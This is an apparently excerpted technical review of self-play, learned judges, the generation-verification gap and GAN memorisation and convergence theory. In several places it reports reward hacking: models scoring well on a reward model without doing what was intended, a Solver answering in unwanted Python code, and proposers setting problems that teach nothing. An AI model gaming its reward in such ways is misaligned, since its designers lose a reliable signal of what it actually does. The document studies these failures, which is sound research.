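Baker and colleagues tested their hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks in the same simulated world. On three of the tasks, agents with hide-and-seek experience did slightly better than both agents starting from scratch and agents trained to explore. On a fourth, which involved counting hidden boxes, they did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore. The fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, seems similar to what hiders practise, but the experienced agents learned it slightly more slowly than those starting from scratch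 and reached the same final score. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily. Hughes and colleagues argue more broadly that self-play in games can produce superhuman players but can't by itself make scientific discoveries that require combining ideas from different fields.

Finally, players have to keep their old skills while they learn new ones. Otherwise they can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new strategy beats the last one but loses to an older one. The hide-and-seek agents showed a hint of forgetting. Their ability to count hidden boxes seemed to come and go during training, although their memory for places improved.

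POET has some protection against this because it keeps many walkers on different courses and lets them replace each other. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to move in a crouch. A copy of it went to a course with stumps, where it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved this upright walker back to the flat course, where further training brought its score to 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues turned off all transfers between courses, POET solved no courses at the highest level of difficulty. Its memory is still limited, since it keeps only 20 active courses and drops the oldest to make room for new ones.

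## The view that the limit depends on what judges the players

A third view is that how far a system can improve through competition depends largely on what judges the players. On this view, competition has no fixed ceiling, but it doesn't guarantee progress either. An opponent makes the task harder, while something else determines which player did better, and training pushes the players towards whatever that judge rewards. The judge may be a discriminator, the rules of chess or another language model.

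In the GAN example, the discriminator gave answer C a score of 0 even though it was the best answer. Suppose instead that A, B and C are answers to a programming problem and a test program scores them. C now gets full marks if it works, even if nobody has written it before.

### Four kinds of judge

| Judge | What earns a reward | What it can't reward |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of samples | Resembling the samples | An answer better than any the source would give |
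| Exact rules or a program | Passing the test, however unfamiliar the answer | Any quality that the test leaves out |
| A learned reward model | A high score from a model trained to rate answers | Merits that the model hasn't learned to recognise |
| Agreement among the model's own answers | Matching the model's most common answer | A correct answer that the model seldom gives |

SPIN uses a fixed set of samples. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports six rounds of a related method, SPIF, on Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. The model's average score on four benchmarks levelled off after the third round, and the paper concludes that self-play of this kind has an upper limit because it is a form of imitation. The plateau could reflect such a limit, but it could also mean that the method stalled early, as SPIN did.

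A program such as a compiler or proof checker can recognise a good answer that is new, but it rewards only what somebody managed to write into the test. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to lift things faster but grips them too hard or moves jerkily.

Marking answers exactly doesn't guarantee useful questions either. In Go or chess, both players are trying to win the same game, whereas a proposer's reward usually depends on how often the solver succeeds. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) calculates that, under the reward it uses, the proposer does best with problems that the solver gets right about a fifth of the time. Such a reward doesn't require the problems to be worth solving. The paper argues that a sufficiently intelligent proposer has strategies that teach the solver nothing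 useful, and that one of them would also work in *Absolute Zero*.

A learned reward model can score an essay or a piece of advice, which no simple program can do. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) describes three ways such scores can fail as training changes the model that produces the answers. The model may find ways to score well without doing what the designers intended. It may start to produce kinds of answers the scoring system doesn't account for. Or its answers may all end up with about the same score, which leaves little to learn from.

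Agreement among answers is the easiest judge to use, and it works when wrong answers differ from one another. But like averaging over chess players, it fails when one mistake is more common than the right answer. The vote then rewards the mistake, and training makes it even more common. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), which reports gains from this kind of training, acknowledges that models without external grounding can reinforce their own errors.

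### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks how far a system could improve with no new information from the world. He imagines a closed system that contains a learning agent, and an observer outside who assesses the agent's performance. The observer's verdicts can't enter the system, so the agent has to learn from a stand-in for them, such as a reward function. Schaul argues that the agent can master any capability if three conditions hold:

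1. Its feedback is informative enough to learn from and stays aligned with what the observer wants.
2. Its experience covers everything the observer cares about.
3. It has enough capacity and computing power.

Schaul considers the third condition the easiest to meet in the long run. If computing power keeps growing, even fairly simple learning methods may eventually meet it. The other two conditions must still be met however much computing power is available. Learning from rewards can correct an agent's behaviour but not the rewards themselves, so if the stand-in rewards the wrong thing, further training can take the agent further from what the observer wants.

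Coverage is a separate problem because the agent generates its own training data, which may narrow to a few kinds of examples. A critic that never ranks a worse answer above a better one can't help if the agent never produces the better one. The hide-and-seek agents, for example, had an exact judge, but their practice did little to improve their performance on other tasks.

Schaul finds that none of the usual training signals for language models is good enough for a closed system. Predicting the next word relies on real text, but can't take a model beyond it. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but collecting them means opening the system. A reward model trained on those preferences can operate inside the system, but it is unreliable on unfamiliar text, and the agent may learn to exploit it.

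Schaul's most concrete example is an agent that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The agent earns a point each time the proof checker Lean accepts a new proof of a statement on a list. It can also write smaller results of its own and save them for later proofs. As these results accumulate, they might lead to a proof of the hypothesis. The system is closed, but the agent can't change the checker. He notes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback.

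For language in general, Schaul proposes many narrow games, each with its own reliable scoring rule. A "meta-critic" would decide which games help overall, and could wait until the agent had played them for a while. This makes judging easier, but it still has to be done well, because a poor meta-critic could keep choosing useless games. Schaul says it is an open question whether any known measure of progress would keep the process on course if the agent also invents the games.

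He nevertheless concludes that open-ended improvement in a closed system is possible in principle. This follows fairly easily from the conditions, because they already assume a great deal by requiring feedback that stays aligned however far the agent develops. His paper includes no experiments showing that a system can meet them.

### The gap between generating and verifying

A language model that judges its own answers can improve only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a way to measure this difference. Let f be the model that generates answers, g the model that verifies them, and J(f) the average quality of f's answers, such as the share that are correct. The verifier's scores determine a weight w for each answer, and reweighting gives a new distribution:

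f_g(y|x) ∝ f(y|x) × w(score_g(x, y))

In the simplest case, w is 1 for answers that pass a threshold and 0 for the rest. The generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement:

gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

Suppose a model gets half its answers right and, as its own verifier, keeps 80 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 40 right and 20 wrong, so accuracy rises from 50 to 67 per cent and the gap is 17 points. If it kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, and training on the filtered answers would not be expected to make it more accurate. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. Here it would be about a third.

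They tested open models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with up to 72 billion parameters, before any fine-tuning for conversation. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and then judged them in several ways, such as labelling each one correct or incorrect, or scoring it after written reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the gap ranged from −3.7 to 0.4 points for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model and from 2 to 6.4 points for the largest, depending on the judging method. With some methods, the relative gap tended to be larger for models whose original training used more computation.

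Song and colleagues also paired different generators and verifiers. A stronger verifier widened the gap, but a stronger generator narrowed it, because its mistakes were harder to detect. This suggests that a fixed judge becomes less useful as the player improves, which supports the view that the judge sets the limit.

In some tests the gap vanished. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 per cent correctly, and checking its own answers added at most 0.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that a model which doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Checking a completed sudoku grid should be much easier than solving the puzzle, but this helps only if the model can carry out the check. On small sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 gained nothing from checking at 7 billion parameters, while at 72 billion its accuracy rose from about 9 to 26 per cent.

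Later work complicates the explanation for trivia. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise correct statements before they could produce them, but more training on the same facts usually closed this gap. Larger commercial models showed a similar pattern. When asked about basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, but it accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of false ones.

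So models can have a gap on facts, at least on those they have only partly learned. But Davidson and colleagues mainly tested models on answers supplied by someone else, while Song and colleagues had each model check its own answers. A model may find its own mistakes more convincing than those of others. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether training on self-checked answers would improve factual accuracy.

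When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on the models' own filtered answers to GSM8K, the gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The 7-billion model became more likely to get at least one correct answer when given a few tries, but less likely when given many. It had probably settled on wrong answers to some questions and stopped producing the rare right ones.

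A comparison that changed only the judge helps explain this loss of variety. The loss occurred when the 72-billion-parameter model judged the small model's answers, but not when they were checked against the correct answers. The larger model accepted some wrong answers, and the small model could still settle on those. The comparison covers one small model and one set of problems, and it doesn't show that a perfect judge allows endless improvement. But it suggests that even a much stronger judge may not solve the basic problem if it still makes mistakes.

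### Language Self-Play

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) have a single language model play both roles in a game judged by a learned reward model. As Challenger, the model writes instructions, such as a question about Montessori schools, and as Solver it responds to them. The Solver is trained to get high scores from the reward model, and the Challenger to write instructions on which the Solver scores badly.

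Let R(q, a) be the reward model's score for answer a to instruction q, let V(q) be the average score over several answers to q, and let V be the average over all the instructions in a round. Training uses these differences:

Solver: R(q, a) − V(q)

Challenger: V − V(q)

If answers to one instruction average 0.8 and answers to another average 0.4, V is 0.6. The Challenger gets −0.2 for the first instruction and +0.2 for the second. A Solver answer that scores 0.5 on the second gets +0.1, because it is above the average for that instruction. A further penalty keeps the model close to its original version, which discourages the Challenger from writing meaningless strings.

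In this version, one role's gain is the other's loss, and neither is rewarded for keeping the exchange useful. In some experiments, the exchanges degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most instructions in Python code, even when code wasn't wanted. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a second score, in which the original model rates each exchange from 0 to 7, with points for qualities such as a clear instruction and a useful answer. Both roles benefit from this score, so the game is no longer zero-sum. They report that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely", though training can remain stable without steadily improving the system.

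They tested the method on a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, using a different reward model. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the original's on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. A model no better than the original would win about a third of the comparisons, since ties count separately. The zero-sum version won 40.1 per cent and the version with the quality score 40.6 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions reached 40.9 per cent, so self-play almost matched it without using those instructions.

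Kuba and colleagues then applied self-play to the model that had already trained on existing instructions. The quality-score version raised its win rate from 40.9 to 43.1 per cent, while the zero-sum version lowered it to 40.0. With the quality score, the win rate rose from 28.7 to 46.3 per cent on the open-ended questions in one part of the test, called Vicuna, but fell on the more typical chatbot requests in another part, called Koala. Kuba and colleagues suspect that the Challenger wrote too many orderly instructions, which is a failure of coverage in Schaul's terms.

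The choice of reward model mattered too. With the one Kuba and colleagues used in much of the early development, higher rewards did not lead to better AlpacaEval results for any method. They conclude that where no verified answers are available, the reward model's judgement and human knowledge of the physical world limit performance. They didn't train until progress stopped or compare a range of judges of known quality, so their experiments are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it.

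### Judges that learn too

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, agree that a frozen judge imposes a ceiling, so they update theirs in every round. To avoid training the judge on its own opinions, they use pairs of answers in which the way each was produced suggests which is better. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's answer to the same task, since only the Solver has practised answering. In the other, the model splits a task into parts, answers each part and combines the results into an answer that ranks above the Solver's single attempt.

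The judge J then learns to give the preferred answer y⁺ a higher score than the other answer y⁻, by reducing this loss:

L = E[−log σ(J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻))], where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

With Qwen3 models of four and eight billion parameters, Chu and colleagues report improvement through at least ten rounds, while the methods they compared it with got worse after two. This is good evidence that a fixed judge was limiting training and that updating it helped. But the judge began as a reward model already trained on preference data. The pairs also rest on assumptions about which answer is better. If combining the parts of a task introduces contradictions, the judge may learn to prefer a worse answer.

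So a judge that learns still needs something to keep it accurate. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, researchers refitted the judge, a reward model, between rounds using a real robot arm's latest attempts. Because the attempts took place in the physical world, they could give the judge information that did not come from the robot's controller. Over two rounds, success rose from 64 to 84 per cent on one task and from 60 to 86 per cent on another, which was 8 to 12 points better than with an unchanged reward model.

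Writing and role-play have no such source of correction. In EvoRS, an AI designer looks for failures in recent scores every five training steps and proposes changes to the scoring system. EvoRS tests each change on the same stored answers and adopts it only if it corrects the failure without worsening scores that were already sound. Li and colleagues report that three separate AI judges rated the resulting writing and role-play higher than those produced with fixed scoring. But the designer can misdiagnose a failure, and the final assessment also comes from models.

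New knowledge doesn't automatically correct a model's judgement. When Davidson and colleagues replaced one of their invented facts with another, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct.

A judge may also stay accurate without retraining, at least for a while. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a test of two judges on 25,600 answers per run from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as it trained. One judge's estimated probability that an answer was right differed from the actual accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, and the other's by 14. The better judge's average reward never rose above the model's true accuracy, so the model had not learned to fool it. The researchers could check this only because they had an answer key neither judge had seen.

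## Where GAN training ends in theory

The proof that a perfectly trained GAN reproduces its training distribution assumes unlimited data, network capacity and training steps. All three are limited in real training, and each limit changes which distributions the generator can reach.

### The best score on a finite dataset

With a finite dataset, the discriminator is trained on only m real examples, so the average over real data in the GAN objective becomes an average over those examples. The 2014 argument still works, but with the empirical distribution in place of the training distribution. If the networks are unrestricted, the best generator therefore memorises the dataset, producing only the m examples, each equally often.

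Matching the dataset instead of the source does little harm when there are only two possible outcomes. If the source produces A 70 per cent of the time and a dataset of ten happens to contain eight A's, the best generator produces A 80 per cent of the time. But almost every photograph is unique, so a generator that matches a set of photographs exactly can only copy them.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, measured how far such a copy is from the truth. Let μ be a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, which is a cloud of points that thins out away from its centre, with variance 1/d in each direction. Let μ̂ be the empirical distribution of m points drawn from μ. Their Lemma 1 says that

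JSD(μ, μ̂) = log 2

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between μ̂ and a continuous distribution takes its largest possible value, the same as for two distributions with no outputs in common. This is because μ̂ puts all its probability on m points, while a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any finite set of points. A discriminator with a list of the m points could tell the two apart every time, however large m is.

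As a result, the unrestricted game ranks generators in the wrong order:

| Generator | JSD from the training examples | JSD from the true distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Produces μ exactly | log 2 | 0 |
| Copies the m examples | 0 | log 2 |

The problem remains after small changes to the set-up. Arora and colleagues also consider the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In high dimensions, this distance between μ and μ̂ is at least 1.1 unless the number of examples grows exponentially with d. Points in this cloud typically lie about 1 from the centre and 1.4 from each other, so a new point almost never falls close to an old one. Blurring the points with a little noise doesn't help much either, because two blurred samples from the same Gaussian still have a divergence within 1/m of log 2.

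### A discriminator of limited size

A real discriminator can't store an arbitrarily long list, because it has a fixed number of parameters. Arora and colleagues therefore define a distance that includes only the differences that some discriminator of a given kind can detect:

d(μ, ν) = max over D of {E_μ[φ(D(x))] + E_ν[φ(1 − D(x))]} − 2φ(1/2)

The function φ turns the discriminator's outputs into payoffs, and in the original GAN it is the logarithm. If φ(t) = t, the distance is the largest difference between the average scores that any one discriminator gives to samples from μ and samples from ν.

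Their Theorem 3.1 gives a number of examples that is enough to estimate this distance. Let μ̂ and ν̂ be the empirical distributions of m examples each from μ and ν. If

m ≥ c p Δ² log(L L_φ p/ε) / ε²

then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p),

|d(μ̂, ν̂) − d(μ, ν)| ≤ ε

The quantities are:

- ε, the error allowed in the estimate.
- p, the number of parameters in the discriminator.
- Δ, a limit on the payoffs, so that φ always lies between −Δ and Δ. The plain logarithm has no lower limit, so the theorem needs a slightly altered version of it.
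- L, a limit on how fast the discriminator's output changes as its parameters change.
- L_φ, a limit on how fast the payoff changes as that output changes.
- c, a constant that is the same for all distributions and networks. The theorem doesn't give its value.

Doubling the number of parameters slightly more than doubles the required number of examples, and halving the error slightly more than quadruples it. L and L_φ matter much less because they appear only inside the logarithm.

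The theorem holds because a network with p parameters can behave in only a limited number of distinct ways. The proof uses a finite set of discriminators chosen so that every possible discriminator is very close to one in the set. The set's size grows exponentially with p, up to a logarithmic factor. For each discriminator in the set, the chance that its average score on m examples is far from its true average shrinks exponentially with m. Once m is large enough relative to p, all the averages are probably close to the true ones.

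This makes the limited discriminator more reliable than the unlimited one, because a low distance on the training examples now implies a low distance on the full distribution. Arora and colleagues show that this remains true throughout training. But a low distance is also easier to reach. They show that d(μ, μ̂) ≤ ε, where μ is the full distribution and μ̂ is the same number m of examples drawn from it. A generator that can produce only those m pictures therefore can't be distinguished from the full distribution, to within ε, by any discriminator with p parameters. Giving the discriminator more real examples doesn't solve this, because the limit comes from its size.

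When the discriminator does no better than chance, the generator may still not have learned the distribution, and there is no easy way to check. *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) notes that GANs, unlike many earlier methods, don't provide a measure of fit such as the probability they assign to unseen data.

The number of pictures in this result is small only compared with the variety that a distribution of images might contain, which can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. For a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million, before the constant and the other factors. CelebA, the face dataset Arora and colleagues used in their experiments, has about 200,000 pictures. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a generator could fool such a discriminator just by copying CelebA, but it doesn't rule this out either,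 because it gives a sufficient number of pictures rather than the minimum.

Generators can also lack variety at an approximate equilibrium. Arora and colleagues prove that a mixture of roughly p/ε² generators can keep any discriminator of size p within ε of the payoff it would get by guessing, even if each generator can produce little more than a single point. A single larger network, with a number of parameters that grows roughly as p², can replace the whole mixture. They add that the results might still look realistic to people if the visual cortex also has only moderate capacity.

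### Stopping before the end

An end point matters only if training gets there. Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization and Memorization*, studied the route in a simpler system called the bias potential model. It has no discriminator, and represents a distribution as

Q(x) = P(x) e^(−V(x)) / Z

Here P is a fixed distribution, such as one that makes every point in a box equally probable. Training adjusts the function V, called the potential, and Z keeps the total probability at 1. Lowering V at some point makes that point more probable. In the main analysis, V is a simple neural network with random, fixed inner weights, so training changes only the outer weights.

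Suppose that some potential V* gives exactly the true distribution Q*, and that training starts from V_0 and uses n examples in d dimensions. Yang and E prove that after training for time t, with probability at least 1 − δ,

KL(Q*, Q_t) ≤ ‖V* − V_0‖²/(2t) + (2t/√n) × (4√(2 log 2d) + √(2 log(2/δ)))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and ‖V* − V_0‖ measures how much the potential has to change. The term with t in the denominator shrinks as the model learns the overall pattern, while the other term grows as the model fits accidental features of the sample.

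Training should stop when the two terms balance, after a time that grows as n^(1/4), where n is the number of examples. The limit on the error then shrinks as n^(−1/4), so with sixteen times as many examples, training can run twice as long and the limit halves. The number of dimensions has little effect because it appears only inside a logarithm. Copying the examples is far less efficient because it only reproduces the empirical distribution, whose Wasserstein distance from the true distribution shrinks no faster than about n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. In 100 dimensions, halving that distance takes about 2^100 times as many examples.

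Yang and E prove that if training continues forever, the model either settles on the empirical distribution or keeps changing indefinitely. In both cases, its divergence from the true distribution grows without limit.

In a demonstration with 25 examples in one dimension, the model fitted the true distribution best after 160 steps. By a million steps, its probability had gathered around the individual examples. The demonstration used a faster training method because memorisation was very slow with the ordinary one. In other tests, with 25 to 200 examples in up to five dimensions, the lowest error shrank roughly as n^(−0.8), where n is the number of examples. This was much faster than the theorem guarantees.

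Yang and E also show that training can run to completion, instead of stopping early, if the size of V is suitably limited. The error then shrinks as n^(−1/2), because the potential can't become extreme enough to pick out single examples.

Does the same thing happen in a GAN? In *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective* (2021), Yang and E analysed a model with a real discriminator but no generator network. Training could raise or lower the probability of each point directly. When the discriminator learns much faster than the rest of the model, the probability density p changes at the rate

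dp/dt = k * (p_data − p)

The symbol k * stands for a kind of blurring caused by the discriminator's limited ability to represent fine detail. Training quickly removes broad differences between the model and the data, but takes longer to remove fine ones, including the exact positions of the examples. Arora and colleagues treated the limited discriminator as a weakness because it can miss a lack of variety. Yang and E argue that it is also an advantage because it delays memorisation.

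In this model, the best stopping time grows as n^(1/3), and the error bound shrinks as n^(−1/6). If the discriminator learns at the same speed as the density, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/8). With enough further training, both versions converge to the empirical distribution.

The extension to an ordinary GAN is only heuristic. Yang and E calculate that the generator's training signal from n examples differs from that of the full distribution by an amount proportional to 1/√n. This suggests that sampling error builds up slowly in an ordinary GAN too. But their proofs don't cover a generator network, whose loss can have many local minima where training might get stuck.

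These results support early stopping as a way to produce new samples from the distribution the training data came from, but not as a way to go beyond that distribution. At best, the model only comes close to it, and further training eventually moves the model away again.

### Why a generator may be slow to memorise

The generator, as well as the discriminator, can delay memorisation. In *Theoretical Insights into Memorization in GANs*, Nagarajan, Raffel and Goodfellow (2018) accept that the GAN objective favours copying the data, but argue that copying is hard for the generator to learn. To memorise completely, the generator has to turn every possible latent vector (the set of random numbers it receives as input) into one of the training examples, but it is trained on only some of those vectors.

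Suppose that a generator has learned to produce copies on all the latent vectors it has practised on. Nagarajan and colleagues ask whether it will also do so on new ones. Under certain assumptions, they show that the usual kind of guarantee has an error that grows with

(number of training examples) / (number of latent vectors used in training)

To make this error small, the number of latent vectors must grow at least in proportion to the size of the dataset. But they argue that a generator could learn to produce realistic new outputs from a number of latent vectors that doesn't depend on the dataset's size.

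Nagarajan and colleagues also trained GANs on seven points arranged in a regular pattern, using a fixed set of latent vectors in each run. The generator learned to produce the seven points from the latent vectors it was trained on. When the set was small, new latent vectors produced a single blob covering all seven points. With a larger set they produced a ring, and with about 50,000 latent vectors they produced seven separate points. From this, the researchers estimate that memorising 50,000 examples would take about 100 million latent vectors. A training run that draws 64 new latent vectors at each step would need about 1.6 million steps to reach that number.

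This estimate is rough because it extends a result for seven points in a toy problem to large datasets. The theorem shows only that one standard way of guaranteeing memorisation fails when there are too few latent vectors, so memorisation could still happen. Still, the argument gives a plausible reason why a generator could produce new images even though its objective rewards copying.

It also agrees with Yang and E's results on the effect of training time. Ordinary GAN training draws new latent vectors at every step, so a longer run gives the generator more training in copying. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend either not training a large generator for too many steps or reusing a limited set of latent vectors.

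### When training never settles

Training may also never settle, as a simple game shows. One player chooses a number x to make the product xy as small as possible, while the other chooses y to make it as large as possible. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, because neither player can then gain by changing its number alone.

Suppose that both players move at the same time, each taking a step in the direction that helps against the opponent's current number. With step size h, the new values are

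x_new = x − hy

y_new = y + hx

Squaring both and adding them gives

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)

So every step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + h²). With a step size of h = 0.1, the distance grows by about half a per cent per step, which makes it about 1.64 times as large after 100 steps and about 145 times as large after 1,000.

The players also circle the equilibrium, moving further away with each step. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0, the first step takes them to (1, 0.1) and the second to (0.99, 0.2). After about 63 steps they have gone all the way round and are 37 per cent further from the equilibrium than when they started, even though every move was a sensible response to the opponent.

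*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) describes a very simple GAN whose generator passes through the right answer again and again without stopping there. Every real example is the number 0. The generator always produces the number x, and the discriminator scores any number v as y times v, with a higher score meaning that v is more likely to be generated. If x starts at 1, the discriminator increases y, which pushes the generator down towards 0. But y is at its largest when the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. y then has to become negative before the generator is pushed back up towards 0, where it overshoots again.

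Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't stop the circling. Mescheder and colleagues prove that with infinitely small steps, x² + y² stays constant. The same is true if the original GAN's logarithms replace the simple product. When the players take turns instead of moving at the same time, training with small enough steps follows a stable cycle.

Letting each player find its best response before the other moves doesn't always help either. Arora and colleagues give an example in which the real data are three equally spaced points on a circle. The generator can produce three points, so it could match the data perfectly. But if all three start in the same place, they stay together. The discriminator learns to favour the real points the generator is missing, and all three of the generator's points jump close to one of those. This repeats forever, and the generator never covers more than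 one real point at a time.

So a rivalry can continue indefinitely, with each player always responding to the other, while the generator gets no better by any fixed standard.

Real GANs don't always circle like this. Earlier work had proved that, under some further assumptions, ordinary GAN training converges if it starts near the equilibrium and the real and generated distributions are both spread through the whole space of possible outputs. But natural images may occupy only a thin surface within the space of possible pixel patterns. In that case, even when the generator is already perfect, the discriminator may still slope in directions that lead off the surface, and this slope can push the generator away from the equilibrium.

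Mescheder and colleagues analysed which training methods converge near the equilibrium in this harder case:

| Method | What it adds to GAN training | Does it converge near the equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | Nothing | Not always |
| Wasserstein GAN | A limit on the discriminator's slope | Not always |
| WGAN-GP and DRAGAN | A penalty that favours a particular slope other than zero | Not always |
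| Instance noise | Random noise on the real and generated samples | Yes |
| Zero-centred gradient penalty | A penalty on any slope, at real or generated samples | Yes |
| Consensus optimisation | A penalty on the size of both players' gradients | Yes |

The result for the Wasserstein GAN holds when the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps for each generator step, which is the usual practice. If the discriminator were trained until it was optimal before each generator step, the method would converge.

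The simplest penalty that works applies only at real examples:

R = (γ/2) × E[‖∇D(x)‖²]

Here ∇D(x) is the slope of the discriminator's output at x, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the game with x and y, the penalty is γy²/2, so the discriminator's step becomes

y_new = y + h(x − γy)

With the penalty, and for γ below 2, the distance from the equilibrium changes by an average factor of √(1 − γh + h²) per step, which is less than 1 whenever the step size h is smaller than γ. With γ = 1 and h = 0.1, players who start at (1, 0) are at less than 1 per cent of their original distance after 100 steps. Without the penalty, they would be 64 per cent further away than when they started.

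Instance noise makes the players converge when the payoff is curved, as in the original GAN. It has no effect on the plain product xy, where the random changes cancel out on average.

The convergence theorem for the gradient penalty applies only if the generator can produce the true distribution, training starts close enough to the equilibrium and the steps are small enough. It doesn't show that a GAN starting from random weights will ever get that close, and it doesn't cover finite samples. The theory is also an incomplete guide to which methods work in practice. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP has been successful despite failing to converge in their simple example. In their tests on two-dimensional data, the gradient penalties did only slightly better than training without any penalty. The difference was larger on images, where training without a penalty soon led to mode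 collapse and the penalty at real examples kept training stable.

Convergence does not help a generator go beyond its data either. In the theorem, training converges to the training distribution. Yang and E compare the penalty on the discriminator to the friction that brings a swinging pendulum to rest. Their model learns from a finite sample and comes to rest at the empirical distribution, so the penalty that stops training from circling also lets it end in memorisation.

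## What trained GANs produce in practice

The theorems describe unlimited training, so they don't establish what a generator has learned by the time training stops. Researchers have checked trained GANs for copies of their data, estimated how many different images they can produce, and looked for outputs not found in the data. Most of these tests date from 2017 to 2023 and used collections of small photographs.

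### Copying

One way to look for copying is to compare each generated image with the most similar training image. A close match proves little by itself, because a new photograph of a horse will also resemble some horse in the training set. In *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) therefore used new photographs as a comparison. They trained BigGAN, a large image generator, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They measured the distance between two pictures by how much their features, as extracted by an image-recognition network, differed. BigGAN's pictures were closer on average to the training set than new photographs were, whereas they would have been equally far from it if BigGAN had learned the training distribution.

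The amount of copying measured depends on which new photographs are used for comparison. Bai and colleagues used CIFAR-10.1, a later collection whose makers had removed near-duplicates of the training images. That removal leaves photographs that are farther from the training images, so even a perfect generator might seem to copy a little. When the researchers used CIFAR-10's own test set, which overlaps more with the training images, they measured less copying.

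They also tried to prevent copying by having the generator's training ignore any of its pictures that came too close to a training image. On average, a training image was 0.15 from its nearest neighbour. Ignoring generated pictures closer than 0.13 reduced copying without making the pictures look worse or worsening their FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), a standard measure that compares the overall statistics of real and generated images' features, where lower is better. Higher thresholds reduced copying further but harmed quality. So some of BigGAN's closeness to its training data had not made its pictures more realistic.

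Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *When do GANs replicate?*, measured how the number of near-exact copies a GAN produces depends on the size of its training set. They trained BigGAN and another leading generator, StyleGAN2, on sets of 200 to 30,000 photographs of faces, flowers or bedrooms. They then drew 1,024 images from each generator and counted those whose pixels nearly matched a training image. This test is strict, since a copy shifted slightly to one side might not count.

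On the smallest datasets, the GANs produced many almost exact copies of training images, and the proportion of copies fell as the datasets grew. Feng and colleagues' formula for this fall is a power law, so each doubling of the dataset cuts the proportion by the same factor, though they call the fall exponential. They also describe the proportion as falling exponentially with the dataset's complexity, which is roughly the number of independent ways its images vary.

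People also rated the quality of the generated images. In three of the six combinations of GAN and dataset, quality was high for the smallest training sets, fell for medium ones and rose again for large ones. The other three showed only part of this pattern. A likely explanation is that a medium-sized set has too many images for the generator to copy but too few for it to learn what such images have in common.

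Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, searched in the other direction. They took a photograph y and adjusted the latent vector z, the generator's input, to make the squared difference between G(z) and y as small as possible. A generator that has memorised its data should reproduce training photographs more closely than photographs it has never seen. Webster and colleagues measured this with

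gap = (median error on unseen photographs − median error on training photographs) / (median error on unseen photographs)

A gap near zero means the generator does about equally well on both. They counted a gap above 10 per cent as a sign of overfitting, and also tested statistically whether the two sets of errors differed. The table shows their results on a collection of celebrity faces.

| Model | Training images | Gap |
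|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, an early image GAN | 26,000 | 1.8% |
| Progressive GAN | 26,000 | 2.2% |
| GAN with a zero-centred gradient penalty | 26,000 | 0.7% |
| GLO, which has no discriminator | 128 | 97% |
| GLO | 1,024 | 76% |
| GLO | 8,192 | 17.5% |
| GLO | 26,000 | 3.7% |

GLO gives each training image its own latent vector and trains the generator to reproduce the image from that vector. Although this teaches the generator to copy, GLO's gap became small at 26,000 images. None of the three ordinary GANs showed detectable overfitting. One of them used the gradient penalty that Mescheder and colleagues recommended, so a penalty that helps training converge need not lead to measurable memorisation in a run of normal length.

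### Why the copying tests disagree

Dataset size explains much of the difference between the results of Feng and colleagues and those of Webster and colleagues. Webster and colleagues couldn't train a good GAN on a set as small as 256 images, so they tested ordinary GANs only on much larger sets. Feng and colleagues found copying mainly on small sets, and BigGAN's copying fell close to zero on the larger sets of faces and bedrooms.

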